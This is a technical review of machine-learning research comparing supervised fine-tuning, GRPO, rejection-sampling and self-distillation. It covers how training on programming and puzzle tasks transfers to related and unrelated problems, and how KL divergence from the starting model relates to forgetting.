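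ICL also doesn't show everything an example contains. At D0, the prompt included the problem to be solved, its solution, and a hint that this was the same problem. Copying the program should have been enough, but a third of the answers failed. With both pseudocode and a hint, the model did better on the retellings than on the seeds, perhaps because GPT-5.2's new statements are clearer than the originals.

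### Subtracting the general gain

Neither SFT nor GRPO has a control like the random example. The closest substitute is the gain on the unpaired problems at D4, taken as a measure of the general gain. Subtracting it from the gains at D1 and D2 leaves a rough estimate of the gain that comes from a problem's relation to its seed:

$$\text{Excess}(i) = \text{Gain}(i) - \text{Gain}(4).$$

This calculation is not in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their published gains. At a D0 score of about 0.6, GRPO gained 0.30 at D1, 0.10 at D2 and 0.13 at D4. (The gain at D2 looks like 0.09 in the table above because of rounding.) Its excess is therefore 0.17 at D1 and −0.03 at D2. SFT gained 0.17, 0.02 and 0.00, so its excess is 0.17 at D1 and 0.02 at D2.

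GRPO leads SFT by 0.13 on the C++ versions and by 0.07 on the retellings, but it also leads by 0.13 on unrelated problems. At this level of recall, GRPO therefore seems to give a general gain without widening the generalisation radius, which ends at D1 for both methods.

The other levels of recall complicate this picture:

| D0 level | SFT, D1 | GRPO, D1 | SFT, D2 | GRPO, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
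| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | – | 0.33 | – | 0.06 |

Each number combines four measured scores, so random variation in the answers alone gives it a standard error of about 0.04. GRPO's advantage over SFT at recall 0.5 and 0.7 is no larger than that. SFT's advantage at 0.4 is about four times the standard error. GRPO's excess at D1 grows steadily with recall, while SFT's stays between 0.12 and 0.22, and this difference stands out more than any single comparison. GRPO seems to keep teaching the model things about the seeds that also work in C++ long after SFT has stopped.

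The retellings show hardly any sign of a gain specific to the seed. The largest excess is 0.06, for GRPO at a D0 score of 0.8, where there is no SFT result for comparison. DAPO, a GRPO variant that Zhang and colleagues also tested, gives similar results, with an excess at D2 of 0.00 at a recall of 0.6 and 0.07 at 0.8. If this small excess is real, GRPO's radius reaches D2 once the model has learned most of the seeds.

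The general gain affects recall too. At a D0 score of 0.6, both methods had gained 0.35 on the seeds, but GRPO had also gained 0.13 on unrelated problems. So at equal recall, GRPO may have learned less from the seeds themselves, with a seed-specific gain of only about 0.22 compared with the full 0.35 for SFT. By this measure, roughly three quarters of GRPO's seed-specific gain carried over to C++, but only half of SFT's. That supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning turns recall into near transfer more efficiently, at least for a change of programming language.

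#### What the subtraction assumes

The estimate is right only if the general gain is the same at every level, which is doubtful. The D4 problems are harder than the seeds, so a general improvement might raise scores at D1 and D2 more than at D4. The excess would then overstate the seed's contribution. The levels also differ in how much scores can improve, but this matters little here. With normalised gains, the excess at D1 for a recall of 0.6 is 22 percentage points for both methods.

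D1 also changes the language, and if the D4 problems ask for Python, as the retellings probably do, they can't show whether the model's C++ changed in general. Given the compile errors, SFT may well have made its C++ worse overall. In that case, its gain from the seeds at D1 is larger than 0.17, because the damage hides part of it. Testing the D4 problems in C++ would show whether this happened.

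The gain at D4 may not be strictly general either. One seed might teach a technique that solves several of the D4 problems, and the subtraction would include that improvement in the general gain even though it came from a single example.

The underlying problem is that every seed with variants in the test was also in the training data. Training two more models, one on each half of the seeds, and testing both on all the retellings would largely fix this. For each retelling, one model would have trained on its seed and the other would not, so differences in difficulty between the levels would no longer matter.

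#### Where the general gain might come from

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for this kind of difference. In its simplified setting, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then uses it to write an answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, so the model broadly keeps the range of strategies it started with. Supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations, and in the limit the model uses no others.

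The seeds have one reference answer each, so the theory would predict that the SFT model loses some strategies needed for other problems. The small drop at D3 fits this prediction, but the unchanged score at D4 doesn't show much loss. Under the theory, SFT's result also depends on how well the demonstrations suit the model. In one of the paper's tests, a Qwen3 model did better on hard science questions after SFT than models trained with reinforcement learning.

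### Another model, more seeds and harder problems

To check whether the results depend on the model, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It is twice the size of the Qwen model and learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. At a D0 score of about 0.5, it scored as follows:

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
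| SFT | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Reinforcement learning again does better than supervised fine-tuning at every distance, but it carries over to C++ far less well than it did with the Qwen model. At the same recall, the Qwen model solved 49% of the C++ versions, while this model solves 13%. Near transfer to another language evidently depends on how well the model could write that language before training.

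Subtracting the D4 gain leaves reinforcement learning with an excess of 0.05 at D1 and 0.03 at D2, and SFT with no excess at either level. This favours reinforcement learning slightly more than the Qwen results do. But the untrained model solves only 3% of the D4 problems, and a general improvement is unlikely to show up there when most of the problems are too hard for the model. This model's ICL scores of 0.66, 0.57 and 0.63 at the first three levels are hard to believe, because they are almost identical to Qwen's even though the two models start from 2% and 24% in C++.

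In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to expect transfer between programming languages in general. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on Codeforces problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Averaged over ten training languages, the model improved little in the new language and sometimes became worse, while training in the target language helped consistently. They chose Llama partly because earlier work had found signs of contamination in Qwen models on programming benchmarks. If Qwen3's training data already included C++ solutions to some of the seeds, GRPO might have needed only to elicit them.

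Wu and colleagues improved the transfer by changing the SFT that came before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on programs for 3,111 problems, each solved in eight languages. Reinforcement learning in C++ or Python then carried over better to Go, PHP and Ruby than it did after SFT in a single language, or after SFT on the same number of programs in the same eight languages with each problem solved in only one. So SFT can teach a model that programs in different languages do the same thing if its data include examples of that, but the benchmark's SFT data contain only Python.

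#### More seeds

Zhang and colleagues report that with 256 seeds instead of 64, GRPO kept its advantage at D1 and a smaller one at D2, but all methods converged at D3 and D4. This conflicts with half of the main result, although they present it as confirmation. In the main experiment, GRPO led by 0.14 at D3 and 0.13 at D4, and the conclusion that reinforcement learning preserves far transfer better than SFT rests on those leads.

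The subtraction would also give a different result in the larger experiment. If the two methods gain equally at D4, a general gain can't explain GRPO's lead at D1 and D2, so the lead must come from the seeds. GRPO would then have a real advantage in near transfer but none in far transfer. The results with 64 seeds suggest nearly the opposite. The larger experiment should be more reliable because it uses four times as many problems, but its results appear only as a graph, and it is unclear why the extra training data would remove GRPO's general gain.

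Zhang and colleagues also describe the Llama results as "converged", which is again generous. Reinforcement learning leads SFT by 0.07 at D3, the same as at D1 and more than at D2.

#### Harder problems

The last check used seeds that the model had failed on in all 32 attempts before training. Progress was slow at first because a group of eight failures gives GRPO no training signal. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row, so 32 failures don't show that the problem is impossible for it. At that rate, about one in thirteen groups of eight would contain at least one success, which is enough for learning to begin.

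Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods at equal gains on these seeds and found the same general pattern. Transfer fell with distance, GRPO's lead was mostly at D1 and D2, and neither method gained much at D3 or D4. This agrees with the 256-seed experiment but, again, not with the main experiment, where GRPO led on distant problems.

### Numbers that do not match

Several of the published results disagree. The most serious disagreement is over SFT after 500 steps with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which has a D2 score of 0.14 in one table and 0.32 in another, with nearly the same D0 score in both. Random variation in the answers can't produce a difference that large. If 0.14 is right, SFT made the model clearly worse at solving the retellings. Zhang and colleagues mention that one of their other runs used a different set of retellings, and that could also have happened here.

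GRPO's scores at a D0 level of 0.5 also come in two versions. They are 0.49 and 0.46 in C++, and 0.34 and 0.37 on the retellings. These differences are as large as some of the effects the subtraction is meant to detect. With the second version, GRPO's excess at D1 falls from 0.16 to 0.14, close to SFT's 0.12.

ICL with the full reference answer scores 0.17 at D3 in the main results but 0.10 in the experiments on prompt contents. The reported loss from a random example at D3 is 0.06, but the score falls from 0.24 to 0.06, which is a loss of 0.18. These discrepancies don't affect the large contrasts, such as ICL's 0.63 against SFT's 0.31 on the retellings, but they make differences of a few hundredths hard to trust.

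### Equal recall with unequal data

No one seems to have replicated the benchmark or replied to it directly since June 2026. The closest work is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, in which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare SFT and GRPO in mathematics, matching them on the amount of training data instead of on recall. They argue that earlier comparisons put SFT at a disadvantage, because GRPO trains on eight answers to each problem and SFT usually on one.

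Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. GRPO raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem scored lower. With as many correct answers to each problem as GRPO had produced during training, about 39,000 in all, SFT came close to GRPO. It matched GRPO when they also added about 98,000 wrong answers, to equal GRPO's total number of attempts. They suggest that wrong answers can still contain useful steps.

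The imbalance is much larger in the benchmark, where SFT trains on one reference answer per seed and GRPO trains on more than a thousand attempts per seed. GRPO's gain at D4 may therefore come partly from the number and variety of its answers, and SFT might also have gained there with more solutions to each seed.

The tests cannot show how far any single problem carries over, because none of the test tasks is paired with a training problem. Some of the improvement also seems to come from the model learning to present its answers in the form the grader expects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2, the GRPO model scored 45.7, and the model trained with SFT on a larger model's answers scored 1.1. A model that had only forgotten the subject matter would still guess right about one time in ten, so most of the SFT model's answers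 must have failed because of their form.

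## Whether the source of the training answers explains the difference

In the benchmark's main experiment, SFT and GRPO differed in both their formulas and the source of their training answers. SFT used answers from an outside source, while GRPO used answers the model wrote itself. GRPO's better transfer could come from training on rewards or from training on answers that suit the model.

One way to separate these explanations is to keep SFT's formula and change the source of the answers, which Zhang and colleagues did in two experiments. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the untrained model generated candidate programs for the seeds, and the researchers trained it on those that passed every test, with the same settings as for SFT. In the other experiment, the answers came from GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

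### The same formula with other answers

These are the scores at a D0 score of about 0.6, with the perplexity of each set of answers:

| | Perplexity | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT on GPT-OSS-20B answers | 4.29 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SFT on reference answers | 2.51 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
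| RFT (own answers) | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| GRPO | – | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. For an answer with $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

which is the exponential of the SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability of a token (a geometric mean). If the figures come from the untrained model, as seems likely, it gave a typical token a probability of 0.77 in its own answers, 0.40 in the reference answers and 0.23 in those from GPT-OSS-20B.

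RFT closes about 70% of the gap between reference SFT and GRPO at D3 and D4, and the remaining 0.04 at each level is little more than one standard error. The source of the answers therefore seems to account for most of the difference in far transfer. It doesn't account for GRPO's lead in C++, where RFT does no better than reference SFT.

RFT's far transfer also came early. After 100 steps the model had gained 0.12 on the seeds and 0.13 on the unpaired problems, so training had helped about as much with unrelated problems as with the ones in the training set. By step 500 its recall had risen from 0.38 to 0.71, but its C++ score had risen only from 0.34 to 0.40, and its scores at D2, D3 and D4 had hardly changed. RFT seems to have produced a general gain quickly and then mostly improved recall.

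At a recall of 0.6, RFT's gain at D1 exceeds its gain at D4 by only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for both reference SFT and GRPO. This makes sense because the model could already write the programs it trained on, so it had little to learn from them about the seeds.

The answers from GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. They lowered the score on unpaired problems by 0.08, and nearly all of that loss had occurred by step 100. The excess at D1 is still 0.12, so the model did learn something about the seeds that carried over to C++, but general damage hid most of it. (The score of 0.23 at D2 comes from a different set of retellings and isn't comparable with the others.)

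Zhang and colleagues conclude that how well the answers match the model determines whether imitation preserves far transfer. The scores at D3 and D4 follow the order of the perplexities. But three sets of answers aren't enough to establish that perplexity itself makes the difference, because the sets may also differ in length, style and the number of solutions to each seed.

Apart from the formula, GRPO differs from RFT in three ways, any of which could explain its lead in C++. GRPO trains on answers from the current model, while RFT uses ones generated before training began. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, and it used a much lower learning rate.

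### A model that teaches itself

Self-distillation uses outside demonstrations but trains on answers that the model writes itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced the version that the benchmark tests, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). With the maze problem, it would work like this:

1. The model sees the maze problem alone and writes an answer. In this role it is the student.
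2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has the reference solution in its prompt as well. It doesn't write an answer. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes a new answer, and the process repeats.

The teacher's weights follow the student's as a moving average, so the only lasting difference between them is the demonstration in the prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token,

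$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $c$ is the demonstration. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −1.39. The student thus gets feedback on every token, while GRPO has only one result for the whole program.

In the benchmark, SDFT reached a recall of 0.61 in 60 steps. At the near levels, it scored 0.51 in C++ and 0.40 on the retellings, both better than reference SFT. At the far levels, it scored 0.13 at D3 and 0.16 at D4, both worse than the untrained model.

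SDFT's gain of 0.11 on the retellings is more impressive than it looks, because its score on unpaired problems fell by 0.06, leaving an excess of 0.17. No other trained model in the benchmark has a clear excess at D2 at this level of recall. If generalisation radius means how far learning from the seed carries over, SDFT has the widest radius of the trained methods, even though it lowers performance on everything else.

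Zhang and colleagues describe the result as in-context learning (ICL) written into the weights. The scores do look similar to those of ICL with the paired seed, which also helped at D1 and D2 and hurt at D3 and D4. After just 20 steps, SDFT already scored only 0.12 at both D3 and D4.

#### Why the original tests looked better

Shenfeld and colleagues report almost the opposite about far transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, medical questions and choosing the right call to a software tool. SDFT did better than SFT on new questions of the same type and caused no significant loss on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, including general knowledge, following instructions and programming. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters from 2025. It answered 98% of indirect questions about them correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

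The new questions in these tests are the closest counterpart to D4, since they come from the same domain as the training examples but do not correspond to any particular one. SDFT raised scores on these questions and lowered scores at D4, so the two studies conflict.

The results may conflict because problems in the tool task have more in common with each other than the programming problems do. Every question in the tool task contains a description of the available tools and a request, and the answer is a call in a standard form, so learning to make one call well probably helps with the next. The solution to a maze problem doesn't help much with a programming problem about a tree with an extra edge, and the model already knew how to format a program.

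The teacher's advantage also differs between the tool task and the maze problem. With a demonstration in the prompt, the model's success rate on the tool task rose from 42% to 100%, and all 50 teacher answers that Shenfeld and colleagues inspected contained valid reasoning. A teacher that has the maze solution in its prompt doesn't need to search for an algorithm. Its student could learn to write as if it already knew the solution, which would hurt its performance on a new problem.

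Shenfeld and colleagues' own results show some signs of this. Their student models sometimes began an answer with a phrase such as "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no text, which the researchers fixed by leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss. When they trained the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions, SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% but made its answers 9% shorter. SFT made the answers 29% shorter and lowered accuracy to 23.5%. Comparing the length of answers at D4 before and after SDFT would be a simple test of this explanation.

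Model size probably matters less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. They attribute this to small models learning poorly from their prompts. The benchmark's model has 4 billion parameters, but it learns well from a paired seed in the prompt, and SDFT's gains at D1 and D2 show that the teacher was useful.

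The training loss may differ too. Shenfeld and colleagues derive a loss that weights each possible token by the student's probability, but found that weighting by the teacher's probability worked better in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe only the student-weighted loss.

*iSDFT* (2026) criticises SDFT for treating the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution rather than as a direction for improvement. It proposes a target that uses less of the teacher's information. That might limit the damage if the damage comes from the student copying everything about a teacher that has the answer in its prompt, including the lack of any search.

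### Hints during reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also trained with hint-assisted GRPO, in which the training prompt contains either pseudocode for the seed's solution or a short statement of its key idea. The model still writes its own programs and is rewarded only for those that pass. Hints should help most on seeds the model rarely solves, where all eight attempts often fail.

The model with the key idea reached a recall of 0.6 in 60 steps and the model with pseudocode in 70, compared with 170 for ordinary GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hints speed up learning but narrow its reach, because the scores at D3 and D4 are lower at the same recall. However, the hinted models had also had much less training. The table adds ordinary GRPO after 60 steps:

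| | Steps | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GRPO | 170 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GRPO with key idea | 60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GRPO with pseudocode | 70 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

After about the same number of steps, GRPO had nearly the same scores at D3 and D4 with or without hints. The model may simply have learned the seeds faster with hints, while its general gain depended on how much it had practiced. Later checkpoints only partly support this. After 110 steps with the key idea, the model scored 0.30 at D4, the same as ordinary GRPO after 120. But at D3 it scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for ordinary GRPO, so the hints may have lowered the score there.

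The hints did not reduce near transfer. The gain at D1 exceeded the gain at D4 by 0.28 with pseudocode and 0.25 with the key idea, compared with 0.17 for ordinary GRPO. Matching on recall makes the hinted models look worse here, because it compares them with a model that trained for more than twice as long.

### Staying close to the starting model

The leading explanation of why training on a model's own answers disturbs its other abilities less is that it changes the model less. Usually many different sets of probabilities would solve a new task equally well, and on-policy training (training on answers from the current model) tends towards one near the starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

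$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under $Q$. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters because the formula averages over answers drawn from $P$.

As an invented example, suppose the untrained model answers the maze problem in one of three ways. It writes a short program that counts touching pairs of lava cells, a longer program that works by another method, or a wrong program. Two trained models both solve the problem every time:

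| | Short program | Longer program | Wrong program | KL from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct programs | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Trained on one longer reference program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The model trained on its own programs no longer produces the wrong ones and still produces the correct ones in the same three-to-one ratio. Its divergence from the untrained model is $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$, the smallest possible for a model that always succeeds. Training on the longer reference program moves the model much further from the untrained one, because it also stops producing a program that worked.

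Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under certain conditions, simple reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet one of these conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

#### Experiments on forgetting

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model for picking up a can. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from larger models. Dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. Models trained with SFT lost a good deal of their earlier ability as they improved on the new task, while those trained with GRPO lost very little, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

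To study the cause, they trained a small network to sort images of digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many ways to be right. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence from the starting network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

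The best evidence that the answers matter more than the method is that a model trained with SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. A separate test on chemistry questions removed the penalty for wrong attempts, so the model trained only on its own correct answers, with new ones at each step. It forgot roughly as little as with GRPO. Training with a method that used another model's wrong answers caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from failures therefore doesn't seem to be what protects earlier abilities.

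Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player makes a target number from a list of others. SFT on answers from a larger model raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare attempts within a group raised the puzzle score by only 7.5 points, but it didn't lower the other scores. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm therefore affected how much the model learned much more than how much it forgot.

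#### Old answers and fresh answers

Chen and colleagues also tested what the benchmark calls RFT, training on correct answers from the initial model, and found that it still caused severe forgetting. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points on other tasks after training on general-knowledge questions this way, compared with 11.9 after SFT on a larger model's answers and 0.5 after GRPO. When they had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing.

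The KL explanation does not easily account for this, because the initial model's correct answers occur in exactly the same proportions as in the closest perfect solution. The likely reason is that the SFT data do not reproduce those proportions. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, and repeated training on a few fixed texts makes those texts very likely. The model can therefore move far from its initial state even though each text was plausible at the start. In the same experiment, the divergence was 3.0 with these answers and 0.4 with GRPO.

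Their result also seems to conflict with the benchmark, where RFT raised scores on unpaired problems. Those were programming problems like the seeds, while Chen and colleagues tested different kinds of tasks, including safety, so RFT could have damaged abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Without a version of RFT that uses fresh answers, the benchmark also can't show whether GRPO's lead in C++ comes from keeping its answers up to date.

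Chen and colleagues doubt that KL divergence predicts forgetting as well as *RL's Razor* claims. In their data the correlation was only 0.52, and SFT on a larger model's answers sometimes moved the model further than RFT but made it forget less. The correlation may understate the relationship, though, because it combines tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. They ranged from 0.4 to 48 on general-knowledge questions and from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown.

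#### A theory of forgetting and its limits

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simple model that gives old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour otherwise. When the two kinds of behaviour don't overlap, SFT on new examples alone has the loss

$$L(\beta) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{a term that does not depend on } \beta.$$

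The first term is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and it reaches zero only when the old behaviour is gone. SFT therefore keeps reducing the old behaviour, however well the model has learned the new one. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this.

In their analysis, reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour partly because they give it a target that already includes that behaviour. Such a target corresponds to training with a KL penalty, so the analysis doesn't explain why GRPO forgot so little in experiments without one. They also prove that SDFT keeps some old behaviour as long as the demonstrations have some influence on the teacher, which is much weaker than proving that it keeps its full level of performance.

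SDFT's benchmark results are the clearest problem for the idea that on-policy training protects other abilities. SDFT trains on answers written by the current student, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' tool task its teacher started out fairly close to the untrained model, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for the SFT model. Yet SDFT did more damage at D3 than any other training method in the benchmark. Training a model on its own answers evidently doesn't protect it if the teacher that grades them behaves in a way that only makes sense with a solution in the prompt.

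Staying close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, could explain why GRPO training didn't make the model worse at unpaired problems, but not why the model got better at them (far transfer).

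## The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for generalising better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) well before the programming benchmark appeared. Much of that reputation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a January 2025 paper whose title became a slogan. Researchers have since repeated and varied its experiment, and most of their objections are to the claim that SFT memorises.

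### Changed rules and changed appearances

One of the two tasks is a card game in which the model sees four playing cards and has to make 24, using each card's value exactly once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. With an ace, a three, a six and a king, for example, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 works under the training rule. Under the test rule that solution fails, but others work, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. The prompt always states the rule.

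In the other task, navigation, the model follows written directions through a city and chooses an action at each point. It is trained to give turns as compass directions, such as "northeast", and tested on relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks also have a version with images, where the model has to read the cards or recognise landmarks in street views.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts images, some SFT on each task. From there they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (PPO), using equal amounts of computing. These are the results under the changed rules, in percent of hands solved or of single navigation steps chosen correctly:

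| | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped a little everywhere, but the largest effects in the table are the drops in performance after SFT. In text navigation, the model could use "left" and "right" before the additional SFT but almost never used them correctly afterwards. This looks more like damage to an existing ability than a failure to transfer a new one.

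A second set of tests kept the rules but changed the appearance. After training on black suits, the model played with red ones. Reinforcement learning raised its success from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the model navigated in cities around the world, where reinforcement learning raised success from 16.7% to 77.8% and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the three percentages are 3, 14 and 2 routes. The gain from reinforcement learning is still convincing, but SFT's loss is only one route.

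The card results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. During reinforcement learning, a checker flagged wrong answers and the model could try again, and the test counted a success on any attempt. With up to ten attempts, reinforcement learning raised success under the changed rule by 6.0 percentage points, but with one attempt the gain was only 0.5. Much of what carried over may therefore have been skill at using the checker's feedback, which the SFT examples didn't include. Chu and colleagues tried adding wrong attempts and feedback to the SFT data, but the model still got worse under the changed rule. They concluded that the problem was SFT itself rather than its data.

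This design can't show how far a single example carries over. All the training examples share one rule, and the test changes that rule, so no test hand is linked to a particular training hand. Chu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal compute rather than equal recall. This matters most for the cards shown as images, where SFT never got much beyond 30% even under the training rule.

But the changed rule does test whether a model can solve a hand that looks the same but needs a different solution. The programming benchmark doesn't test this, because its near-transfer problems look different but need the same solution.

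### Models that ignore their instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment with two text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts use the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves, and the test prompts use different names, for instance the numbers 1 to 4. SFT again did very badly under most of the new rules.

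They then kept the new rule in the prompt but graded the answers by the old one. On Sokoban, the Qwen model scored 93%, nearly as high as the 98% it reached with the original prompt. The Llama model scored 68% on cards, compared with 71%. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they had stopped paying attention to a part of the prompt that had never changed during training. (The Qwen model on cards was an exception. It hardly ever applied the old rule and got some hands right under the new ones.)

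If that is the problem, varying the rule during training should fix it. Lin and colleagues tried this, and separately tried SFT on answers that included written reasoning. These are Llama's results on cards, in percent:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
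| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failure Chu and colleagues found. They did in Sokoban, where success with renamed moves rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. But on the original card test (the column with 11, 12 and 13), varied rules raised success only to 6%, or from 6% to 7% for Qwen. Written reasoning accounted for nearly all the improvement, even when every training prompt stated the same rule.

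The model seems to fail the card test in two ways. It ignores the stated rule, and it can't calculate with cards worth more than 10, which it never had to use in training. The second failure may well be memorisation in the ordinary sense. When all face cards count as 10, four cards can form only 715 different sets of values. Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 demonstrations, so most hands in a test under the training rule had probably appeared in training, and the model could have remembered their solutions.

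The same explanation doesn't work for Sokoban. After training only on six-by-six boards, the Qwen model with answers-only SFT solved 64% of ten-by-ten boards, compared with 34% for the reinforcement learning model.

These results may not be a clear win for SFT. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying what reinforcement learning had found. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. The reinforcement learning baseline for Sokoban was weak, with Llama solving only 43% of the training version, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning and varied rules. On cards, the two methods were close under the training rule. With five cards, Llama did better after reinforcement learning, but Qwen solved 22% of hands after reinforcement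 learning and 29% after SFT with reasoning and varied rules.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing a rule is a small shift compared with changing the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning usually carried their gains in mathematics further. Because the published models also differed in size and data, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. The SFT answers came from the larger Qwen3-32B. These are average scores on four tests of each kind:

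| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

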